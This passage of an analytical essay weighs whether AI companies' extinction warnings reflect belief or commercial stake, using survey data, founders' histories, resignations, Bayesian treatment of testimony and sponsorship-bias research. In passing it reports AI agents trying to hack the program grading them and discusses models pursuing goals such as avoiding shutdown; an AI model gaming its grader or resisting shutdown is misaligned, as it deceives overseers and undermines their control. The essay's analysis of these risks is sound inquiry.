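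The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. If the distraction argument is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the results for immediate harms, with probabilities adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. A low probability means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

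| Study | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 in the US | AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | as above | Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 4,800 in the US | AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
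| 3 | as above | AI's ability to cause them (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | as above | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | as above | Impact if they occur (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The third study had more participants and did not reproduce it. In the first study, contrary to the distraction claim, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more able to cause immediate harm, and this was the only result that clearly passed the threshold. Participants in the third study thought AI more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

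This is strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the scarcity Calo had in mind, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a parliament that spends a week on one bill has less time for others. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after a single short exposure in 2024, not after weeks of front-page news like that of September 2026.

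The record of governments is mixed. Kayser-Bril notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The warnings clearly changed what politicians talked about. But the bans on emotion detection at work and in schools still became law in 2024, and they address the kind of present harm that the warnings were said to hide.

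Critics of the industry can also turn the warnings against it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' own words to ask why ruthless private firms should have so much power over the future, whether or not extinction is likely. That question would be unwelcome to a company that talked about the end of the world to avoid scrutiny.

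### Soares and Yudkowsky's reply

Soares and Yudkowsky think most of this discussion is beside the point. On their If Anyone Builds It page, they write that questions about executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". In their view, the danger is equally real whether or not talking about it raises money. They ask readers to consider instead whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

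They are right that motives cannot settle how a machine will behave. But their reply answers only the claim that warnings serve the seller. Pure motives do not demonstrate a capability, and even a true warning can take up a legislator's time. They also rely on facts about people when it suits them. They mention that they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI and that academics without corporate incentives share their fears. They also cite a guess of 15% by Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, though a trade regulator's guess is not evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

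In his Jacobin essay, Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that somebody runs repeatedly, and says its "goals" are only the researchers' description of what it regularly does. He thinks criti-hype turns this harmless way of speaking into the idea that a model's goals are real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

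Seymour's argument proves less than he wants. A thermostat has no inner life, but its setting still causes the boiler to light. Route-planning software will add a fuel stop to a lorry's trip from Hamburg to Madrid without wanting fuel, because the lorry cannot get there otherwise. Programs that search for ways to complete a task can find intermediate steps that nobody requested, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to hack the program grading them. His objection is much stronger against stories in which a machine comes to resent its makers or fear death, such as one paper's prediction that AI would become aware of its own mortality.

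## Whether the stake produces the belief or the belief produces the stake

Calo and Seymour argue that warnings about AI help the companies selling it, but both think most of the people giving those warnings are sincere. That sincerity doesn't show whether their belief led to their stake in AI or came from it.

An *incentive effect* occurs when a stake changes what its holder says or believes. Lying is the crudest kind, but a stake can also lead people to emphasize whatever suits them, or to interpret the evidence in their own favor without noticing. A *selection effect* occurs when people who already hold a belief take roles that give them a stake in it.

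A survey of AI company staff can give the same result whether employees believed AI was unprecedented before they were hired or came to believe it afterwards. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 engineers believe AI is unprecedented, and that AI companies hire 100 of these believers and 80 of the others. Believers then make up 56% of the 180 staff, though nobody has changed their mind. Now suppose that the companies hire 180 of the engineers at random instead. About 36 of them will be believers, and if another 64 adopt the belief after a year in the job, the share is again 56%.

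Even in the second case, pay may not be the reason. The 64 converts might have changed their minds because of what they saw at work, which would make their conversion good evidence. If an engineer joined because she already agreed with the company, she didn't change her mind for money. But this kind of selection makes agreement among her colleagues less informative, because a company that attracts people who already agree with it will be full of them whether or not they are right.

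### A stake assigned at random

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning the stake themselves. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as opponents in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to play the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and facts. Before bargaining, each student predicted what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned money or marks for a close guess.

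The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that bargained without further instructions, plaintiffs predicted on average $21,783 more than defendants did. In the group's earlier experiments with this case, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'. The reward for accuracy makes it unlikely that the students were bluffing. Their bias also cost them money. Every five minutes without a settlement added $5,000 to each side's legal fees, and the pairs that never settled had started out $41,800 apart in their predictions, compared with $6,562 for the pairs that settled.

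People seem to become biased while reading the evidence. In an experiment published in 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues told some pairs of participants which side each person was on only after they had read the case file. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. If the same holds for AI, it matters whether someone studied the evidence before or after joining an AI company.

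Telling people about the bias did not help, and they expected their opponents to have it but thought themselves immune. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. It cut the average gap to $4,676, too little to distinguish from zero in a group of 23 pairs. Professional training offers limited protection. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side of a personal injury case, and they note that earlier studies found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among practising lawyers too.

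Employees of AI companies are in some respects more exposed to self-serving bias than these students, who had held their roles for about an hour and knew that their estimates would be checked against a judge's figure. That doesn't mean employees exaggerate the danger. An engineer would find it uncomfortable to believe that her work may kill everyone, and more comfortable to believe that her product is powerful, its risks are manageable and her employer is more careful than its competitors. Self-serving bias should therefore inflate capability claims more reliably than risk claims at an AI company, though it could well inflate risk claims at a charity that exists to warn people.

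### What the founders said before they had companies

If a stake produces a belief, the belief should appear after the stake. Alexander relies on this when he says that the leaders now warning about AI gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. The record supports his claim for some of them and is more complicated for others.

Shane Legg is the clearest case of someone whose belief came before his stake. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, and ended it by warning of a machine that would come close to absolute power. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Legg's beliefs also helped produce his stake. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor in DeepMind, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference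 organised by Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI.

Musk said in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he compared building it to summoning a demon. He did not co-found OpenAI until December 2015. But he had already invested in DeepMind, though he said he did so to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. The timing of his later conduct is harder to defend, because he incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause.

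Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, only ten months before OpenAI's launch. In May he wrote to Musk that nobody could stop AI from being developed, so somebody other than Google should get there first. In June he said in public that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. People often talk about a subject for months before founding a company in it, so the order of events in his case shows very little about whether the belief produced the stake or the stake produced the belief.

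Amodei is the most important case, because the charge of regulatory capture rests mainly on Anthropic. Alexander cites a conversation in October 2013, when Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, to question MIRI's strategy. The conversation is good evidence that Amodei was interested in the subject before he had any commercial reason to be, but he was not giving the warnings he gives now. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Yudkowsky described an AI that covers the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible, and thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. In the edited transcript, also published by MIRI (2014), Amodei doubts that an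 AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because it included perceptual systems that nobody fully understood.

In 2013 Amodei was one of the doubters in the room, though he did not dismiss everything. When Yudkowsky said that an error in a system that modifies itself could twist its future purpose, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly." He became much more concerned over the next few years, while working at Baidu, Google and then OpenAI. An incentive effect would produce that order of events, but so would learning, since AI improved quickly in those years and he was watching it from close by.

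By 2017 Amodei's position resembled his present one. jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, describes him as a machine learning researcher who was concerned about the risk and thought that the most valuable safety research would also help with current problems. In a podcast that year, quoted by Alexander, Amodei said he hoped organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they neglected safety. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to work with an international body similar to NATO.

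Amodei's 2026 plan for agreements between companies and then between governments has a precursor from 2017, when he was a salaried employee of OpenAI, which was a non-profit and trailed Google's DeepMind. He probably did not invent the idea to protect a lead, because he wanted cooperation when his employer was behind. He still had a stake in 2017, though a smaller one, because he ran OpenAI's safety team, and the team would matter more if people thought AI was dangerous.

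Some sceptics, including LeCun, pass the same test. Zuckerberg dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2016, long before Meta sold anything like today's chatbots. LeCun and Legg disagree about the danger, so the early dates of their views can't show which of them is right.

### People with and without a stake

Alexander also says that experts outside AI companies are just as concerned as those inside them. His main evidence is the 2024 survey in which more than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey is part of a series by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has questioned authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series.

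*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares answers by employer in a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or comparable disempowerment. Asked about the overall effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, both groups gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes. Industry researchers gave slightly more to "extremely good" ones, 12.75% compared with 10%. If working for a company made people more fearful, or more willing to say so, industry researchers should have given higher numbers for catastrophe.

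The comparison has weaknesses. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and industry's share of respondents was 61% of its share of non-respondents. Having too few industry answers would not alone distort a comparison of medians, but the industry researchers who replied might differ from those who did not. "Industry" also covers many firms that gain nothing from talk of superintelligence.

The survey's funders, Coefficient Giving (under its old name) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were also interested parties. Grace replies in *FAQ* that funding for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anybody. But it was presumably easy to find because the funders already shared the concern, so this is not very reassuring. Her account of the method is a better answer. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the researchers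 offered $50 to attract people with no special interest in it. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else, so committed worriers cannot account for that result.

People who had thought a lot about the subject were more worried, with a median of 9%. Grace and colleagues admit that this could be selection, because people who are already concerned have a reason to think about it more. The size of the difference also varies between their tables. In one, 71% of the people who had thought most about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while in another the median for that group is 5%. These figures cannot both be right, so the finding is best treated as rough.

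Critics have also objected to asking researchers for a probability of extinction, and to the survey's links with effective altruism, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. The wording of such questions matters. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues mention, answers from members of the public differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues also found that 55% of researchers thought other people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. A figure of 5% or 10% is therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk. But academics and company researchers answered the same questions, so the wording affects the comparison between them less.

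But academics also have a stake in the field's importance, and many of their students will go on to work for AI companies. Universities and companies could share a bias that a comparison between them would not reveal. A better comparison would include people whose careers do not depend on AI.

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, come close. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 88 of them and specialists in several fields about extinction. At the other extreme, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* presents answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security. The table compares these groups with Grace's researchers.

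| Group | Year | Catastrophe caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in AI | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Specialists in existential risk | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers in academia | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers in industry | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
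| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The questions and years differ, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are consistent with a selection effect. The median in the summit survey is five times that of AI researchers in general. One reader of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain beliefs, given them memos arguing for those beliefs, and then asked for their opinions. The reader thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

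The superforecasters' estimate complicates Alexander's argument. In 2022, superforecasters, who didn't have careers in AI, thought extinction about one-eighth as likely as AI specialists did. Specialists may overrate the importance of their subject, or superforecasters may have known too little about it, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

Recent forecasts show the groups much closer together on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public on the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters also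 expected faster progress in AI capability than experts did. They expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

If AI experts had high expectations because of their careers, superforecasters should expect slower progress and less harm. On these two questions, superforecasters expected faster progress and slightly more harm than the experts did. This is good evidence against the idea that only people in the industry take its capability claims seriously. It is less informative about extinction, which is far worse than an accident that kills 50 people. Even the experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. They gave a median chance of 2% that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if progress is slow to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

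### When a resignation is evidence

Some people have given up money, or expected to, in order to warn about AI. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Let *C* be what it costs an employee to resign and speak out, *F* the value of the fame, funding or new work that may follow, and *V* what it is worth to her to give a warning she believes. A sincere employee will resign if *F* + *V* is greater than *C*. An insincere one gets no *V*, so she will resign only if *F* alone is greater than *C*. A resignation therefore distinguishes the two only when *C* is between *F* and *F* + *V*. If *C* is $2 million and *F* is $500,000, only a sincere employee would resign, but if *F* is $3 million, an insincere one would too.

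Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 comes closest to the ideal case. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He refused, although he expected this to cost him equity that Alexander values at $2 million. After the agreements became public, OpenAI changed its policy and let former staff keep their vested shares, so he did not lose the equity. The reversal does not weaken the signal, because he could not have counted on it when he refused. He was also little known to the public at the time and had no obvious reason to expect fame to make up for the loss.

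Geoffrey Hinton gave up relatively little when he resigned from Google in 2023. He was 75, had sold his start-up to Google ten years earlier and had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Leaving removed a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to take more notice of him. Alexander is careless to say that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, was affiliated with a major AI company, because this became true of Hinton only when he resigned.

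Bengio remained a professor in Montreal while others went to work for technology companies. He acquired a different kind of stake in 2025, when he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Funders including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy gave it about $30 million. His public warnings came two years earlier, so the money cannot have prompted them, but his organisation now depends on people who share his concern.

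Coxon's case is less clear than Kokotajlo's. He gave up Anthropic shares that had not yet begun to vest, weeks before a record share offering, and the loss may have been very large. But by 2026 anyone leaving an AI laboratory with a warning could expect an audience. Kokotajlo had since started a non-profit and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, and *Time* had put him on its list of the most influential people in AI. Each time someone gains a platform by resigning, the likely *F* rises for the next person, whose resignation is then weaker evidence of sincerity. Coxon may not have wanted the attention his post received, but he could have foreseen much of it.

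Alexander says there are dozens of others like Coxon and Kokotajlo. That number is hard to interpret without also knowing how many employees left because they thought the danger was exaggerated, and how many stayed for the same reason. Such people seldom announce their views, and journalists would have little reason to report them if they did. The resignations the public hears about are therefore a selected sample, even if every one is sincere.

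A sincere person can be completely wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker from New York, spent about $140,000, most of his savings, on advertisements saying that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. Kokotajlo, unlike Fitzpatrick, had worked at a leading AI laboratory and could give technical reasons for his fears, but his sacrifice does not make those reasons any better. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, far above the figure most AI researchers give.

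### Exaggerating a belief one really holds

Alexander has a stake in this argument, since he helped write *AI 2027*. But he makes a strong case that company executives did not invent the fear of AI to sell products. He is less convincing on whether they now exaggerate it. Someone who has thought since 2013 that AI may be dangerous can still say "within twelve months" when she privately thinks five years, or choose the more frightening of two honest estimates to get a politician's attention.

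Altman's record shows that an early statement guarantees little. A reader who knew only his 2015 warning could not have predicted his cheerful forecast in 2023 or his support for a slower pace in 2026, and so cannot use the warning to judge whether any of the three statements is exaggerated.

Alexander's remaining argument is that a corporate plot to spread fear would be extremely foolish. That works against a deliberate plan but has less force against an incentive effect, which needs no plan. Babcock's plaintiffs each read the file alone, and most still leaned toward predicting the higher awards that suited them.

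Inside the companies, though, commercial pressure has often favoured reassurance. In a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley said that when he presented his plan for a coalition of laboratories, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. The mild wording of Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern, and so does Coxon's report that executives sound more worried in private. If he is right, executives' public statements understate their fears, and the wish to reassure customers, investors and staff has shaped those statements more than any advantage in frightening people.

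## How far to discount a claim that must be taken on trust

An outsider can rarely tell whether someone from an AI company is exaggerating, playing things down or saying exactly what he thinks. But she can estimate how much weight to give his claim by asking how likely he would be to make it if it were false. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain every morning is right on every wet day, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

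Philosophers use the word *testimony* for an assertion that the hearer must take on trust. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how far testimony should change her mind. The *prior odds* are the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false, as she saw them before anyone spoke. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule multiplies the two:

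odds afterwards = prior odds × (chance he says it if true ÷ chance he says it if false)

This arithmetic depends only on the two chances, so the result is the same whether a speaker with a stake is lying or has sincerely talked himself into the claim.

### One claim and three speakers

Suppose a new AI model is said to be able to design a working drug without human help, and very few people have been able to use it. A reader thinks the claim has a 5% chance of being true. She might then hear from a scientist who has tried the model and has no stake in it, from the maker's head of sales, or from an executive at a rival company who would lose customers by admitting that the model works. The percentages in the table are invented for the example.

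| What she hears | Chance of this if true | Chance of this if false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neutral scientist says it works | 80% | 5% | 16 | 46% |
| The head of sales says it works | 95% | 60% | about 1.6 | 8% |
| The rival concedes that it works | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% |
| The head of sales says nothing | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.7% |

Of 2,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true. The scientist would vouch for 80 of those and for 95 of the 1,900 false ones, so 46% of her endorsements would be right. The head of sales would vouch for 95 true claims and 1,140 false ones, so 8% of his would be right. The rival would concede only 30 true claims and 19 false ones, so 61% of the rival's concessions would be right.

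The rival is the best witness, even though he keeps quiet about most true claims. This is why a *statement against interest*, one that costs the speaker something if people believe it, deserves extra weight. His silence lowers her belief only to 3.6%, since he would usually be silent anyway. Praise from the head of sales is nearly worthless, but if he changes the subject when asked about the model, she should almost rule out the claim. A much weaker claim than she expected from him is similar evidence against it.

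### What a stake takes away

A stake in a claim makes a speaker more likely to assert it even when it is false, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If the head of sales would praise the model regardless, the ratio is exactly 1 and the reader stays at her original 5%. "He would say that" is therefore a reason to ignore his praise, but not evidence that he is wrong. His praise would count against the model only if he were more likely to praise a failure than a success, and a critic would need separate evidence of such an odd habit.

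The answer depends heavily on how often he would praise a model that doesn't work, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If he would do so 60% of the time, the reader should put the chance that this model works at 8% after hearing his praise. At 30% the chance is 14%, and at 10% it is 33%. Two people who agree that he is biased may therefore disagree a great deal about how likely the model is to work.

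More speakers help only if they add independent evidence. Suppose ten of the maker's employees vouch for the model, each with the same habits as the head of sales. If they decided independently, the reader could multiply their likelihood ratios and reach 84%. But if the same bonus scheme leads all ten to speak whenever one of them would, they count as one witness, and she should stay at 8%. Real groups fall somewhere between. A single concession from the rival, added to what the head of sales said, would take her to 71%.

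In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. These companies compete, so the signatories didn't all share one commercial interest. But many had read the same research, and some had presumably talked one another into signing, so the letter shouldn't be counted as 1,300 separate observations. It is good evidence that worry about automated AI development is common inside the labs, but much weaker evidence that the worry is correct.

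People with different priors also reach different conclusions from the same testimony, even when they agree completely about how reliable each speaker is. The next table shows this for three readers.

| Belief beforehand | After the neutral scientist | After the head of sales | After the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 61% | 97% |

This causes particular trouble for claims of novelty, because the dispute is largely about the prior and whether the record of earlier technologies should set it. Someone who trusts that record might say the claim was unlikely to begin with and comes only from people selling AI. Her point about the sellers may be sound, but by calling the claim unlikely she assumes what she set out to prove. Neither the sellers' interest nor testimony from more insiders who support the claim can settle which prior is right.

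### When motive is a fair objection

C. S. Lewis called the mistake of treating a motive as a refutation *Bulverism*. In an essay first published in 1941, he invented a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. Bulver's mother replied that her husband said so only because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he didn't need to show that an opponent was wrong if he could explain how the opponent came to be so silly. Lewis noticed that either side of a dispute can do this. It is as easy to guess why a capitalist wants capitalism to be good economics as why a communist wants the reverse, so if motives refuted arguments, both would be wrong.

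Lewis also imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Lewis wrote that to find out whether this is wishful thinking, somebody has to check the sum, and studying the man's psychology won't help. That is right when others can see the accounts. But if the man refuses to show them and asks for a loan, his need for money is relevant to whether he should be believed. Most of the warnings of September 2026 were closer to this second case.

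Douglas Walton, a philosopher who wrote several books on fallacies, worked out when such suspicion is legitimate. In one example, Wilma argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and Bob points out that she is president of a coal company, so nobody should take her argument at face value. Walton thought this was reasonable, because her position gives Bob grounds to ask what she has left out and to want better evidence from her than from somebody else. Bob would commit a fallacy if he concluded that acid rain must be as bad as people say, or refused to hear her evidence. Walton also thought that the type of conversation matters. People expect partiality from a salesman or a lawyer and allow for it, but it does more damage in what looks like an impartial inquiry.

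Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) is more sceptical about arguments from bias, because anyone can find a bias on either side of almost any question. People may favour a moon colony because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose one because they dislike new technology. Each side sees its opponents' bias much more easily than its own. Experimenters tried to make a neutral video about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but supporters of each side thought it favoured the other. So whoever sets the discount is likely to set it too high for claims they dislike.

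The people with the most at stake in a claim often know the most about it, which makes it harder to decide how far to discount what they say. A teacher has more to lose from a cut in teachers' pay than a plumber does, and also knows more about teaching. Bayes' rule can account for both facts, since a stake makes false claims more frequent and good information makes honest mistakes rarer, but it doesn't show which effect is larger. VandeHei and Allen relied on insiders' knowledge when they called it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, while those who suspect marketing rely on insiders' stake in the claim.

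Alexander still thinks it fair to mention a bias if it is surprising news, if someone can measure it, or if a less biased source is available. News of a hidden tie, such as the five undisclosed company roles behind the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, changes the calculation's estimate of how readily a speaker makes false claims. Measuring the bias replaces a guess about that rate with a figure. A less biased source adds testimony with a higher likelihood ratio. Repeating that Amodei runs an AI company does none of this, because readers already know it.

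### Talk that costs nothing

The speakers in the table have fixed habits, but real speakers adjust to their audience. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of what is now called *cheap talk*, statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot verify. In a simple version, an expert knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The listener wants the response to match the danger. The expert wants it to be 10 points stronger, and the listener knows this.

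If the listener took the expert's numbers at face value, he would add 10 to each. If she subtracted 10 to compensate, he would add 20, and so on, so exact numbers cannot work. Rough ones can:

1. The expert says only "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30.
2. The listener responds with the middle of each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".
3. At a danger of 30, the expert would like a response of 40. Both available responses are 25 points away from that, so he has no preference.
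4. Below 30 he does better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high". He therefore has no reason to lie.

The stronger the expert's conflict of interest, the vaguer his message must be to be credible. He can credibly distinguish three levels of danger when he wants only 5 points too much, but when he wants 25 or more, he can convey nothing and the listener should ignore him.

A reader might therefore believe an interested expert who says a danger is serious and still give little weight to his exact figure. But the model assumes that she knows which way he is biased and by how much. If she isn't sure whether he gains by frightening people or calming them, she doesn't know whether to raise or lower his estimate.

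Speakers can escape the problem by exposing themselves to a penalty if their claims are false. A prospectus does this for claims specific enough to sue over, but much less for cautious ones such as the warning reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Reluctance can also become weaker evidence of sincerity, because if audiences give extra credit to people who seem to be speaking against their own interests, promoters have an incentive to sound reluctant.

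### Distortions that researchers have measured

Medicine has the best evidence about how far money distorts claims, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

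| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harm favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more frequent in sponsored studies. The figure for harm comes from only four papers, and its interval is too wide to support a conclusion either way. The last row suggests that some of the distortion arose after the data were collected, when people wrote up what they meant. Readers could not have caught it by looking for careless methods, because sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on the usual measures and better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors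 from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the difference.

How large such an effect looks depends a good deal on how one expresses it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared 409 trials and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those that companies paid for alone and 80% of those they paid for together with others. The odds ratio is 2.9, which sounds enormous, but the risk ratio is only 1.15. Unfavourable results were well under half as common in the trials that companies paid for alone, at 8% against 20%.

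Stock analysts at investment banks have a more obvious conflict, because their employers want business from the companies the analysts rate. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) studied companies that had recently gone public. Analysts at the bank that had managed the share sale issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms, and the shares they recommended went on to do worse. Brad Barber and colleagues found that across the profession, at the height of the boom in 2000, about three-quarters of all recommendations were "buy" and about 2% were "sell". If half of all shares deserved a "buy" and all of those got one, then half of the undeserving shares got one too. A deserving share was therefore at most twice as likely to get a "buy" as an undeserving one, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.

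Some investors had already learned to discount analysts' praise. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) found that large investors bought after a "strong buy", barely reacted to a "buy" and sold after a "hold", while small investors took the recommendations literally. The large investors treated lukewarm praise as a bad sign, and a reader should treat silence from a head of sales the same way.

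Researchers have measured how common industry ties are in AI research, but not how far those ties change results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. It found that 28% of the papers overall, and more than a third of those from 2024, had an author with a company affiliation. The field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted only papers that acknowledged company funding, and found that these made up 10% of papers at ten leading conferences from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may fund better work,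 or their work may get more attention. Neither study tested whether the findings suited the funder.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how findings could suit the funder without fraud. A company can publish only the results it likes, or fund academics who already share its views without interfering in their work. It can also vary the standard of proof. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election used stricter corrections. Among people who left the platform, votes for Trump fell by 2.6%, with a corrected probability of 7.6%, and the researchers treated this as no effect. Under the looser standard, it would have counted as an effect. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice,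 but the problem is that the researchers did so inconsistently. These examples come from social media and do not give a figure for how far to discount claims about AI.

### Why a risk ratio of 1.27 is not a discount

How far to discount a company's claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares true claims with false ones from the same source. A risk ratio such as 1.27 compares sponsored studies with other studies. It does not determine the likelihood ratio, so it can't be used as a standard discount for every company's claim.

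Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Independent trials then favour the drug half the time, and their likelihood ratio is 4. Company trials, at 1.27 times that rate, favour it 63.5% of the time. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- Companies might test more promising drugs, of which 72.5% work. Their trials are as honest as anyone's, the likelihood ratio is still 4, and a doctor should not discount them at all.
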